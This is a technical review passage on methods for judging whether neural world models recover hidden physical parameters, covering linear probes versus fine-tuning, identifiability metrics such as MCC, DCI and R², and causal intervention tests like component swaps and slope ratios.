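The main example is planetary motion. A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system, predicted held-out positions with an R² above 0.9999. The masses are constant within a sequence and differ between sequences, so they are contexts. The force on a planet depends on both the masses and the planet's changing distance from the star.

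Fine-tuning gave much worse results. After Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 small datasets whose labels were linear functions of the true state, it often gave similar outputs for very different states. They then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), does not include distance. The same procedure found Newton's law, m₁m₂/r², for a model that received the true state.

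Experiments on Othello models suggest that such models learn only what their original task requires. After fine-tuning to output the board, a model often produced a wrong board that still had the right legal moves, which were all it had needed to predict the next move. Othello models with a stronger inductive bias towards the board also learned new tasks about the board better, so the test measures something of practical value.

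### The reply that adaptation destroys what it measures

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the orbit model did contain the relevant physics and that fine-tuning damaged it. They keep the model frozen and fit one linear probe, with the same weights at every time step. Their theoretical argument concerns models that predict the next state by adding an update g(h) to the current state x, where h is the model's internal activation. Let s be a physical quantity that depends on x, and Δs its change over one step. For the best fixed linear probe W, they derive

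E‖Wh − Δs‖² ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²·Var(x) + O(Δt⁴)

The left side is the probe's average squared error. In the first term on the right, ε is the model's error in predicting the next state. If the model predicts well, its update is close to the true change in state. The proof assumes that this update is roughly linear in h.

The second term comes from using the same weights everywhere. How much s changes for a given change in state depends on the current state, but a fixed probe can only use the average. K measures how quickly this rate of change varies across states, and Var(x) measures how widely the states are spread. K is zero for a quantity that is linear in the state, such as momentum, but not for gravitational force, because its direction changes as the planet moves. The last term covers curvature within a single time step Δt and shrinks rapidly as Δt gets shorter. C₁ and C₂ are constants that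 depend on the steepness of s and the size of the model's updates.

The inequality sets an upper limit on probe error, so good prediction and low curvature guarantee a small error, but poor prediction does not guarantee a large one. It therefore does not support Internò and colleagues' claim that the probe fails if the model fails to predict. The inequality is also uninformative for a hidden context. A rod's length does not change during an episode, so Δs is zero, and a probe with all its weights set to zero has no error. Whether a linear probe can read a constant mass or length can therefore only be settled by experiment.

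Their first experiments used simulated fluids. They trained several networks to predict the next state of a turbulent gas layer, the envelope of a red supergiant and a supernova, then probed for total internal energy. The test simulations lay outside the training range, with 9 new cooling rates for the gas layer, 3 new stages of the star's evolution, and 27 new environments for the supernova. The table shows the probe's average percentage error for each method.

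| | Gas layer | Red supergiant | Supernova |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear probe | 36.9 | 18.2 | 140.4 |
| Separate linear probe for each time step | 22.1 | 15.4 | 93.2 |
| Neural probe | 37.2 | 19.1 | 125.5 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 32.5 | 23.4 | 65.0 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 41.2 | 21.1 | 18.3 |
| Linear regression on the raw input | 58.5 | 88.2 | 142.1 |

The correlation between the fixed probe's predictions and the true energy was 0.83 for the gas layer, 0.91 for the red supergiant and about 0.2 for the supernova. The supernova is the most instructive case because the networks themselves predicted it badly, with next-state errors of at least 0.30, against 0.02 for the best red supergiant model. The fixed probe failed too, but fine-tuning the whole model reduced the error to 18.3% (±18.5), so the model must have learned about energy from the labels during fine-tuning.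 Although that result varied widely, it is a good reason not to credit the original model with what it can do after fine-tuning. The neural probe did not have this problem, since its error stayed at 125.5%.

The other two simulations are weaker evidence for the fixed probe than they first appear. Internò and colleagues present linear readability as a consequence of good prediction, yet one red supergiant model with a next-state error of 0.04 had a probe error of 92.5%, while another with a next-state error of 0.09 had a probe error of 25.6%. The comparison with the raw input is also uneven. In the gas layer simulation, internal energy is 1.5 times the pressure summed over the grid, and pressure is one of the model's inputs. The probe on the activations used the same few weights at every grid point and summed the results, whereas the regression on the raw input had a separate weight for each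 of 65,536 numbers. A probe with shared weights on the raw input could have multiplied pressure by 1.5 and summed the results. The formula Internò and colleagues recovered from their probe, 1.48 times pressure, may show only that the activations preserved pressure.

### The same orbits, measured both ways

Internò and colleagues then repeated the orbit experiment of Vafa and colleagues, with 50 test sets outside the training range. The fixed linear probe's force predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values and an average error of 24.5%. Fine-tuning only the last layer gave a correlation of 0.65 and an error of 45.3%, and full fine-tuning gave 0.05 and 81.5%. Full fine-tuning also changed the deeper layers substantially. Speed and distance became harder to read from the units that changed most, but mass did not.

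This is strong evidence that a failure after fine-tuning does not show that the information was absent beforehand. The explanation is less certain, because every orbit used for fine-tuning in the replication had a star of mass 1.0, so the model had no labelled examples of how force varies with the star's mass. Poor results for other stars are therefore unsurprising, whatever information the model contained at the start. The comparison with the linear probe is fair only if the probe was fitted on equally narrow data. The correlations for speed and distance also fell by only about 0.15, which is hard to describe as erasure.

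The figure of 0.91 is probably also somewhat too high, because Internò and colleagues chose which layer to probe by comparing all the layers on the same 50 test sets. In the early layers, a neural probe did better than the linear one, and the information became linear only in deeper layers. A linear probe fitted to an early layer alone would therefore have missed much of it.

A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, and it is questionable whether that amounts to Newtonian structure. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on orbits and varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, linear probes predicted force with an R² of about 0.9 and the geometry of the ellipse, such as its axes, with an R² of 0.998. With two positions, the R² was 0.999 for force and about 0.9 for the geometry. A probe can therefore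 predict force fairly well from a model that mainly fits ellipses. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from their probe is consistent with this reading, because it contains 1/r² only as a separate added term, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the star's mass.

Liu and colleagues also found a simpler reason why the original orbit model might have struggled. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model learned a separate representation for each. A linear probe could recover the bins' true positions from these representations with an R² of only 0.86. Distances and forces computed from such distorted representations would be unreliable.

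Two members of the Internò team have since become more cautious about linear probes. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) call the usual test "too permissive", because in a wide enough network even random features allow a good linear readout. They propose also running the regression in reverse, to measure how much of the embedding's variance the true parameters explain. In a simulation with two parameters, two trained networks both had a forward R² of 1.000, but their reverse R² was 0.99 and 0.78. The random features needed about 100 dimensions to match the trained ones in the forward direction, so the objection is much weaker for a context embedding with two or ten dimensions than for a transformer layer with 768.

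The fixed probe is better for testing the narrower claim that a parameter can be read from an embedding, because fine-tuning changes the embedding. Vafa and colleagues instead asked whether a model uses the true state when it learns a new task from little data. A model might fail to do so even if the force can be read from its embedding. Repeating the orbit experiment with varied star masses in the fine-tuning data, and fitting the linear probe on the same orbits, would show how much of the gap between 0.91 and 0.05 comes from fine-tuning itself.

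## The view that recovery must be defined up to a stated transformation

A linear probe can score an R² of 1 on an embedding in which every coordinate mixes several parameters. Identifiability theorists hold that the researcher must state which transformations of the true values are acceptable before anyone can say whether this counts as recovery. Some researchers who study agents accept this from the outset. For example, *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs Transferable Model-based RL in a Handful of Trials* (2020) describes its learned variables as an embedding of the true parameters that in general neither equals them nor has as many dimensions.

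### Three classes and their scores

A pendulum illustrates the three classes of transformation that Joshi and colleagues list. Its length l and mass m are each measured in standard deviations from the mean. The embedding (−m, 2l) differs from the true values only by permutation and rescaling. The embedding (l + 0.5m, 0.5l + m) is affine, meaning that it has the form z = Ac + b, where c lists the parameters, A is an invertible matrix and b is a constant. The embedding (l³, m³) is elementwise nonlinear because it cubes each parameter separately.

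The R² of a linear probe, averaged over the parameters, suits the affine class because a linear probe can undo any A and b. For permutation and rescaling, the most common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each of the d parameters with a different coordinate and uses the pairing π with the highest total correlation:

MCC = (1/d) · max over π of Σⱼ |corr(cⱼ, z_π(j))|

The MCC can use Pearson correlation or Spearman rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values. With Spearman correlation, the MCC can also be used for the elementwise nonlinear class of transformations.

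The DCI disentanglement score, named after disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, starts from a separate probe for each parameter. The experimenter notes how important each coordinate is to each probe, for example from the absolute size of its weight. If pᵢⱼ is the share of coordinate i's total importance that goes to parameter j, the coordinate's score is

Dᵢ = 1 + (1 / log d) · Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

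Dᵢ equals 1 if coordinate i matters for only one parameter and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is the average of the Dᵢ, weighted by each coordinate's total importance.

For independent, normally distributed l and m, the example embeddings score as follows:

| Embedding | Class | Linear R² | MCC, Pearson | MCC, Spearman | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−m, 2l) | permutation and rescaling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
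| (l + 0.5m, 0.5l + m) | affine | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| (l³, m³) | elementwise nonlinear | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 |

All three embeddings determine the length and mass exactly, so the low scores do not indicate missing information. An R² of 1 supports a claim of recovery up to an affine transformation but nothing stricter. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and the related field of nonlinear independent component analysis, and found that 25 relied on MCC, 9 on R² and 2 on DCI.

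### Testing the scores on constructed embeddings

Joshi and colleagues then tested the scores themselves. They drew parameters at random, typically 1,000 samples of five parameters, and computed the embeddings from them by formula rather than training encoders. They therefore knew how well each embedding recovered the parameters, so they could attribute any misleading result to the score.

One test made the parameters correlated. The MCC of a linearly mixed embedding then rose as high as 0.97, almost the score of a perfect one. The pendulum example shows why. If length and mass have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between l and l + 0.5m is

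(1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ)

The MCC of this mixed embedding rises from 0.89 at ρ = 0 to 0.99 at ρ = 0.9, although the encoder has not changed, because most mixtures of two nearly identical parameters resemble both. For (l + m, l − m), however, the MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.60 over the same range, because l − m comes to resemble neither parameter. This mixture is a counterexample to Joshi and colleagues' statement that the MCC of a mixed embedding approaches 1 as the correlation becomes extreme. In their test, DCI dropped to nearly zero with any appreciable mixing, so it could not distinguish a mixed embedding from a useless one. R² was unaffected by the correlation.

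Another test removed parameters from the embedding. Joshi and colleagues prove that DCI stays at 1 even if the embedding retains only one of ten independent parameters, because lost parameters have no importance and so no weight in the average. Yet one of their plots shows DCI falling steadily as parameters are removed, probably because many tree-based probes rescale the importances to sum to one for each parameter, even one that the probe cannot predict. MCC stayed at 1 because their version averages only over the parameters that have a partner. Average R² fell in proportion to the number of parameters lost. Studies of hidden contexts usually report each parameter separately, so a lost parameter has its own R² near zero.

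A third test used embeddings with more coordinates than parameters. When several coordinates jointly encoded each parameter, as a sine and cosine encode an angle, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per parameter to about 0.65 with ten, even though the embeddings lost no information. When the coordinates were linear mixtures of the parameters, DCI rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the embedding grew, although the parameters were still just as mixed.

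Finally, they scored random embeddings that contained no information about the parameters. With n samples, a chance correlation has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. MCC selects the best match for each parameter, and the largest of q such correlations is about

√(2 log q / n)

For an embedding of 512 numbers and 100 samples, this is √(2 ln 512 / 100), or about 0.35. Scores in Joshi and colleagues' experiments were higher, reaching 0.83 with half as many coordinates as samples, while held-out R² stayed near zero. They conclude that the ratio of coordinates to samples, q/n, governs the inflation, and they advise against using MCC when this ratio exceeds about 0.1. But q enters their formula only through its logarithm. With 512 coordinates and 1,024 samples, the ratio is 0.5 but the formula gives only 0.11, so the formula depends much more on the number of samples than on the ratio.

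According to the paper's overview, R² passes three of the four tests, all except the one with missing parameters. However, a table in the same paper also marks it as failing with oversized embeddings, because it collapsed for one nonlinear construction. R² is still the safest of the three scores for a context embedding, partly because it tests for less. It stays at 1 under mixing that MCC and DCI are supposed to detect.

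### Parameters that depend on one another

The list of true parameters can be redundant. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit with a resistor, described by its temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Resistance depends on temperature, R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)), and Ohm's law sets V = IR, so only two of the four parameters can vary freely. An embedding that contains only T and I, or only V and I, loses no information.

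A robot simulator has the same redundancy if the experimenter probes for a rod's length, mass and moment of inertia (ml²/3), because an embedding of two numbers can determine all three. In the tests by Joshi and colleagues, R² correctly stayed near 1 when the omitted parameter was a function of one other parameter, such as its cube. When the omitted parameter depended jointly on two others, as voltage does, even a nonlinear probe failed to capture the relationship, and R² fell.

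Parameters can also be related without one fully determining another. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, consider a variable c₂ = a·c₁ + e, where e is independent noise. If an embedding contains c₁ and nothing else, a probe for c₂ still has

R²(c₂) = R²(c₁) · a²Var(c₁) / (a²Var(c₁) + Var(e))

Suppose longer rods are usually heavier, with a = 1, Var(c₁) = 1 and Var(e) = 0.25. A probe could then predict mass with an R² of 0.8 from an embedding that contains only length. It would do as well on held-out rods with the same relationship between length and mass, so testing on them would not reveal that the embedding omits mass.

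Yao, Huang and colleagues propose a different score, T-MEX. For each parameter, they test whether the embedding still depends on it given the values of all the others, then count the results that differ from the intended pattern. In a simulation with three related hidden variables, they trained an encoder to represent only one, and made a corrupted version by mixing the other two into its output.

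| | T-MEX (lower is better) | R², intended variable | R², other two variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Corrupted version | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54, 0.66 |

Mixing in the two unwanted variables lowered their R², so anyone judging by R² alone would have thought the corrupted version contained less of them. T-MEX detected the corruption in all 50 simulated datasets. A simpler remedy in a simulator is to draw the parameters independently, but this isn't possible with recordings of real robots and real loads.

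### Parameters that affect the data only in combination

Physics sets a limit that better training cannot remove. Suppose an encoder observes a mass m moving on a spring of stiffness k. Newton's second law gives m·x″ = −k·x, where x is the displacement and x″ the acceleration. Dividing by m leaves

x″ = −(k/m) · x

A 1 kg mass on a 10 N/m spring and a 2 kg mass on a 20 N/m spring move identically from the same start because they have the same ratio of stiffness to mass, k/m. Their histories are the same, so every encoder gives them the same embedding, and an encoder can at best recover k/m.

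This also limits probe scores. Suppose the logarithms of stiffness k and mass m are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If an encoder captures only k/m, and does so perfectly, a probe can reach an R² of 1 for log(k/m) but at most 0.5 for log k or log m. An experimenter who probed only for stiffness and mass would conclude that the encoder was mediocre.

Actions can remove the ambiguity. If the agent pushes with a known force u, the equation becomes x″ = −(k/m)·x + u/m, and m can be inferred from the response. But actions are not always enough. Even when the agent applies torque, the pendulum's motion depends on gravity, length and mass only through g/l and ml². Doubling gravity and length while dividing the mass by four leaves its response to every torque unchanged. When Iannotta and colleagues varied all three in Pendulum, no encoder could have separated them. The agent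 did not need them separated, as long as the reward depended only on the motion and the torque. This fits their finding that the best learned context did as well as the true values in that setting.

Yao, Muller and Locatello (2024), in *Marrying Causal Representation Learning with Dynamical Systems for Science*, call a system structurally identifiable if different parameter values never produce the same trajectory. Their counterexample is x′ = a·b·x, where one can find only the product ab. To find such combinations, one can derive an equation in only the observed variable, its derivatives and the parameters, then scale it so that the leading coefficient is 1. The remaining coefficients are the identifiable combinations, as *Persistence-infectivity trade-offs in environmentally transmitted pathogens change population-level disease dynamics* (2018) explains for a model of infection. For a spring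 with mass m, damping b and stiffness k, the equation is x″ + (b/m)·x′ + (k/m)·x = 0, so one can find b/m and k/m from the data.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics from Video*, recover these two coefficients, β₁ and β₀, from video. Their encoder turns each frame into a single number y, and training adjusts the encoder and the coefficients until y″ + β₁y′ + β₀y is close to zero. An extra loss term prevents the encoder from outputting a constant. However, y could still be a distorted version of the true position x and obey an equation with the wrong coefficients. Wang and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the object passes through every position in some range with at least three different velocities.

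The core of the proof is short. Write y = f(x) and let v be the velocity. The true motion obeys x″ = −γ₁v − γ₀x. Substituting this into the equation for y gives

f″(x)·v² + (β₁ − γ₁)·f′(x)·v + β₀f(x) − γ₀x·f′(x) = 0

At a given position, this is a quadratic equation in v. A quadratic has at most two solutions unless all its coefficients are zero, so if this one holds at three different velocities, every coefficient must be zero. Then f″ = 0, so f is a straight line, and β₁ = γ₁ and β₀ = γ₀. The scale of y remains unknown, but β₁ and β₀ do not depend on it.

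A lightly damped pendulum meets the condition in one clip, because each swing is slower than the one before. A heavily damped pendulum returns to rest without swinging, so the method needs three clips with different speeds. In a simulation where both coefficients were 4, three suitable clips gave estimates of 4.02 and 4.04, while three unsuitable ones gave 2.35 and 2.76.

Wang and colleagues also tested real pendulums with strings of 0.45, 0.90 and 1.50 m and estimated their lengths as 0.50, 0.97 and 1.60 m. Converting the coefficient β₀ to a length requires the value of gravity. The estimates hardly varied between clips, but all three were 7 to 11% too long. The proof assumes noiseless, continuous observation of a system that obeys the equation exactly, and real footage only approximates these conditions.

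### Theorems for learned world models

Wang and colleagues knew the form of the equation, whereas Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove a recovery theorem without that knowledge in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* The LeJEPA method trains an encoder to give similar embeddings to related observations, such as two moments in a video, while keeping the embeddings normally distributed.

The theorem assumes that the hidden variables s are independent of one another, follow a standard normal distribution, and change between the two moments according to

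s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) · e

Here e is fresh normal noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the moments. Let h(s) be the embedding of the observation that s produces. It must have as many coordinates as there are hidden variables. Training minimises the average of ‖h(s′) − h(s)‖². Klindt and colleagues prove that an encoder reaches the lowest possible loss only if h(s) = Qs, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. This is stricter than recovery up to an affine transformation.

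This is because nonlinear functions of s are harder to predict. Any function of normal variables splits into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, whose correlations between the two time points are ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. At ρ = 0.9 these are 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73, so every nonlinear part raises the loss. Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and a distribution that stays the same over time, only those with normal variables guarantee linear recovery.

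The theorem applies to quantities that change, such as joint angles, but not to a hidden context such as a pendulum's length. The length is the same at both moments, so ρ and all its powers equal 1. Nonlinear distortion then does not increase the loss, and any normally distributed function of the length reaches a loss of zero. For imperfect training, Klindt and colleagues bound the average squared error by D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)), δ is the excess loss and ε measures how far the embedding's covariance is from the identity matrix. This bound also grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

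Even for joint angles, recovery depends heavily on the data. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated two-joint arm. When the angles were drawn as the theorem requires, a linear map between angles and embedding had an R² of 0.95 in both directions. When the angles came from a trained agent's movements, predicting the embedding from the angles never gave an R² above 0.5. Predicting the angles from the embedding, as ordinary probes do, gave 0.80 and 0.78 for the two joints in the best setting. The agent's data broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment does not show which one mattered most.

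Other theorems cover settings closer to an agent's. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) describes a theorem for world models with actions, which again guarantees recovery up to a rotation if the actions are varied enough. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) proves that short blocks of an agent's trajectory, including a few future steps, determine the hidden context up to an equivalence class.

Yao, Muller and Locatello show that pairs of trajectories that share some parameters can partly overcome the general impossibility of recovering constant parameters when the form of the equation is unknown. Given episodes with the same mass and different lengths, an encoder can isolate a part of its embedding that contains all the information about mass and nothing else, up to an invertible function. A simulator can produce such pairs easily.

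An embedding that is correct only up to a rotation still mixes the true variables. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, separate them using each variable's footprint, the set of observed quantities it affects. If one variable moves an object and another changes its colour, a mixture of the two affects both position and colour. DSReg starts from such an embedding, estimates how the observations respond to each coordinate, and searches for the further rotation that makes these responses as few and as small as possible. Zheng and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this search recovers the variables up to order and sign, provided that no two variables have the same footprint and that their effects do not cancel systematically.

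In Zheng and colleagues' experiments with encoders trained on images, DSReg performed as well as a rotation fitted to the true values. They scored it with MCC, which is reasonable here because the variables were independent. The footprint condition would be a problem for the pendulum, because its length and mass generally affect the same recorded angles and velocities. Zheng and colleagues have so far tested DSReg only on simulated or rendered data.

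### When a remapping does no harm

A common objection is that a remapping may not matter, because the embedding is meant for another network. For affine mixing with matrix A, this is correct in principle, because a policy can undo the mixing just as a next-state predictor can. If its first layer would apply weights W to the true parameters, it can apply WA⁻¹ to the embedding instead and adjust the bias. Training may be slower if A nearly erases some combination of parameters, but the best achievable policy is the same.

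Klindt and colleagues prove a version of this for planning. If the cost of a plan does not change under rotation, as with distance to a goal, planning in the rotated embedding gives the same actions and total cost as planning with the true variables. In their arm experiment, straight-line plans in the embedding trained on normally distributed angles had costs statistically indistinguishable from those of plans made with the true angles, while plans made with the other encoder had higher costs. A cost that applies to only one joint changes under rotation, so the planner would first have to learn which direction in the embedding corresponds to that joint.

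Whether a nonlinear remapping is harmless depends on how the variable will be used. Yao, Huang and colleagues show this for the estimation of causal effects. Any invertible function of a hidden variable is enough if the variable is only something to adjust for. But if it is the cause or the outcome under study, a distorted version gives the wrong effect size, because the effect size depends on the variable's scale. Likewise, a policy can work with the cube of a mass, but an engineer checking a load limit needs the mass in kilograms.

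Mixing matters most for components that use only a few coordinates. In Zheng and colleagues' example, a household robot must slide a cup to the left without moving the knife next to it. If one coordinate mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, changing that coordinate affects both. In six tests with such restricted components, including image editing, control from few examples and detection of unexpected events, the DSReg rotation improved every average result, while probes that used all the coordinates did equally well with or without it. A policy that receives the whole embedding is more like those probes, so theory alone gives little reason to expect that separating the parameters will help it generalise.

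## The view that only use by the model counts

Suppose an encoder stores a pendulum's length in one coordinate of the embedding, but the network that predicts the next state gives that coordinate a weight of zero. A probe can read the length with an R² of 1, yet erasing the coordinate changes none of the predictions. Some researchers, including Liao and Cao, conclude that the test of whether a model has recovered a parameter should be whether the model uses it, not whether a probe can read it.

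The natural test is to change the stored value and see whether the output changes. Some methods delete the readable information, and others, including Liao and Cao's, replace it. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) describes both kinds in a short history of the approach.

### Replacing one component

Let h(s) be the activations of a hidden layer when the network receives state s, and let φ(s) be the quantity of interest, such as energy. The procedure begins with an ordinary ridge probe, whose weights w point in some direction in the space of activations. Dividing w by its length gives a unit vector û. The experimenter then picks a state s and a donor state s′, and overwrites the component of h(s) along û with the donor's:

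h_new = h(s) + û · (û·h(s′) − û·h(s))

Everything at right angles to û stays as it was. The rest of the network runs forward for one step, and the experimenter records Δg, the change that the swap caused in one number computed from the output. The change that the donor should have caused is Δφ = φ(s′) − φ(s). Over many pairs of states, the score is

τ = corr(Δg, Δφ)

A τ near 1 means the output follows the donor's value, and a τ near 0 means it does not consistently rise or fall with that value. Liao and Cao repeat the procedure with a random direction and with a probe fitted to shuffled values, and require a τ of about 0 from both.

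In the pendulum network described earlier, τ for the energy was −0.01 despite the probe's perfect score. Liao and Cao then froze the network and trained a new output layer, or head, on the same activations to predict the highest angle the pendulum would reach, which depends only on the energy. The same swap now gave a τ of +0.97. Because a correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect, they also fitted a line to Δg against Δφ. Its slope was 0.0000 for the next state and 0.0891 for the highest angle, about 25 times the slope for a random direction.

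They found the same contrast for the energy of an electrical circuit and the angular momentum of an orbiting particle, and in networks that take a history as input instead of one state. They also tested Poseidon-B, a fluid model with 158 million parameters that other researchers had trained. A probe recovered the fluid's kinetic energy with an R² of 0.92, but swapping that component gave a τ of only +0.06 for the model's own prediction, compared with +0.85 for a new head trained on the frozen activations.

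### Energy is easy to ignore

Energy was of little use to the pendulum network, because the network already received the angle θ and the angular velocity ω. For unit length and mass, the energy is ½ω² − g cos θ, with θ measured from the hanging position. Liao and Cao acknowledge this and call next-state prediction from the full state the worst case for finding that a network uses a conserved quantity. Kinetic energy in the fluid model is similar, because the model receives the velocities that determine it.

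The τ of +0.97 is also weak evidence, because it describes the new head. If the head were the original probe, w·h + b, its output after the swap would be w·h(s′) + b. This is the probe's estimate of the donor's energy, so τ would be close to 1 whenever R² was. The output of a head trained to predict something that depends on energy will change when the energy component changes. That change is not evidence about the frozen network's own prediction, which is the same as before.

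Training the whole network on a different target is a fairer test of the claim that the objective determines the result. Liao and Cao did this for a wave on a 32-point grid. A probe read the energy with an R² of 0.99 from a network trained to output it, but with an R² of only 0.13 from a network trained to predict the next state. An ordinary probe would therefore have been right about both networks. Their main table nevertheless lists the wave's energy as readable at 0.99 and unused in next-state prediction, apparently combining the R² of the first network with the τ of the second.

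A hidden context such as length is not part of the current state, so a next-state predictor has more reason to use it than to use energy. But this reason can be weak in practice. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, define the "predictive headroom" of an environment as

I(c; s′ | s, a)

This is the information that the context c adds about the next state s′ once the predictor has the current state s and action a. It equals how much the lowest achievable log loss, the standard penalty for a probabilistic prediction, would fall if the predictor were also given c.

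In one of Smirnov and colleagues' environments, a small grid, a hidden wind pushes the agent in a fixed direction throughout an episode. Revealing the wind lowers the loss by 0.871 if every wind is equally plausible at every position, but by only 0.077 at the positions a randomly moving agent actually visits. The wind carries the agent towards one wall, so the agent's position already indicates the wind, and once the agent is against the wall, the wind has little effect. When Smirnov and colleagues moved the agent to a random position every two steps, the reduction in loss rose to 0.723.

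The figures describe what a perfect predictor could gain, since they don't come from trained world models. In the original wind environment, a world model could ignore an accurate embedding of the wind and lose almost nothing. If a model there didn't use its embedding, we would learn more about the environment than about the encoder.

### What a τ near zero can miss

A swap changes only one direction, and the model may use a copy of the same information elsewhere. For example, an embedding (l, 1/l) stores the length of a pendulum's rod twice. A linear probe for length puts all its weight on the first coordinate, but the pendulum's equation of motion contains 1/l, so the predictor might well use only the second. Overwriting the first coordinate would then leave the predictions unchanged, even though they depend on the length.

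Liao and Cao found evidence of such copies in networks with an energy-related output. As the hidden layer grew from 8 to 64 units, the probe's R² stayed at 0.97 or 0.98, but τ rose from 0.61 to 0.70 at 16 units and then fell to 0.19. They attribute the decline to redundant copies, so they treat their positive scores as lower bounds. Redundant copies could also make their scores near zero too low. In the pendulum, they partly addressed this possibility by swapping as many as 16 directions at once, which still affected the next state no more than random swaps did.

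Another problem is that effects can cancel, so τ can be zero even when a predictor uses a pendulum's length perfectly. Suppose the length in its embedding is changed from 1 m to 0.5 m. For a rod at rest 30 degrees to one side of upright, the predicted angular velocity after 0.05 seconds changes from 0.375 to 0.75 radians per second. For a rod 30 degrees to the other side, it changes from −0.375 to −0.75. The change raises the output in the first case and lowers it by the same amount in the second, so τ is zero if the data contain both sides equally.

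The energy results are open to the same objection. In all the small systems that Liao and Cao simulated, the quantities with a τ near zero stay the same when every position and velocity reverses its sign, while the predicted positions and velocities reverse. Linear momentum, the only quantity whose τ was far from zero, also reverses. Liao and Cao instead explain this exception by noting that momentum is a weighted sum of the velocities that the network outputs, so a swap along its direction shifts the output mechanically. Both explanations fit, and measuring the size of each change without its sign would help to distinguish them.

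The exact values that Liao and Cao report also look unreliable. They give a τ of −1.02 for the momentum of two masses on a spring, which is impossible because a correlation cannot be below −1, and elsewhere give −0.69 for what appears to be the same case. For the pendulum's energy-related target, a more conservative version of the calculation gave +0.17 instead of +0.97, though the sign was the same.

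### Twelve models with the same probe score

The most practical argument for measuring use is that it may reveal failures that a probe misses. Liao and Cao trained twelve models on a task with a shortcut, an easy cue that gives the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. A probe read the quantity that the models should have used with an R² of 1.00 in every case. For each model they then calculated

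gap = τ for a target that requires the quantity − τ for the model's own output

Six of the models failed outside the training distribution. The models that relied on the shortcut had an average gap of −0.13 and an accuracy of 0.14, while the robust ones had an average gap of +0.66 and an accuracy of 1.00. Across all twelve models, the correlation between gap and accuracy was 0.97.

The paper's strongest result is that a perfect probe score clearly did not guarantee that a model would generalise. The correlation adds less than it seems to, because the models form two groups, and any measure that separates two compact groups will have a correlation near 1 with their accuracy. It remains open whether the gap could rank models that rely only partly on the shortcut, or predict failure in a task that was not built around one.

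### Hidden mass, drag and stiffness in PokeWorld

Tan and colleagues test use on parameters that are hidden in the sense that matters here. In their simulator, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes an object around a flat arena. Each episode has its own mass m, drag γ and contact stiffness k, and none of them changes the object's appearance. The velocity v follows

m · dv/dt = f_contact − γ·m·v + f_wall

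where the contact force has size k·d^(3/2) when finger and object overlap by a distance d. Mass determines how much a push speeds the object up, and stiffness determines how sharp the peak of the contact force is. When nothing touches the object, the mass cancels and only drag matters:

v(t) = v₀ · e^(−γt)

The object then glides a distance of v₀(1 − e^(−γt))/γ in time t. In 0.8 seconds, or 16 time steps, an object with a starting speed of 1 travels 0.66 units at the lowest drag in the simulator (0.5) and 0.24 at the highest (4). A world model that ignored drag would forecast the same distance at both drag levels.

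The world models receive camera images and the forces applied to the finger, and in some versions also touch and the finger's own position and velocity. They predict embeddings of the scene up to 16 steps ahead, from which a fixed linear probe reads the object's predicted position. To measure use, Tan and colleagues regress the forecast on the hidden parameter, holding constant the other parameters and the state from which the forecast starts. They do the same with the simulator's true outcome and divide one slope by the other:

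S = (slope of the forecast) / (slope of the true outcome)

If the true distance falls by 0.10 for each unit of drag and the forecast falls by 0.05, S is 0.5. A value of 1 means the forecast depends on the parameter as strongly as the physics does, 0 means it does not depend on the parameter, and a negative value means it changes in the wrong direction. Unlike τ, S does not involve editing the embedding, so it cannot miss a copy of the parameter that lies outside the probe's direction, but it does not identify which part of the embedding the forecast relies on.

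The readout and use tests gave different results for drag. On histories that included contact, a linear probe recovered drag from the main model with an R² of only 0.12, although the sensor data held considerably more information about it. The model's forecast glides were somewhat too short overall, but they shortened with increasing drag at about the right rate (a slope ratio of 1.04).

This comparison is imperfect because the low R² comes from histories with contact, while the slope ratio comes from glides. The probe did much better on glides, though still well below what the sensor data allowed. A model could forecast correctly even if a linear probe recovers drag poorly, because the model could store the object's speed and the distance it is about to glide without storing drag separately. Drag would then follow from the ratio of the two, which a linear probe cannot compute.

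Tan and colleagues found the opposite case in another model, which they trained with extra prediction targets chosen so that each hidden parameter enters them linearly. For drag, the target was the change in the logarithm of speed over four steps, which equals −4γ times the length of a step. On glides, a linear probe could then read drag almost perfectly. But the model forecast that objects would glide further when drag was higher, which is the reverse of the true effect. Training had rewarded the model for storing drag to predict the extra target, but the output that forecast the scene did not use it correctly.

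### Readable mass and the effect of a push

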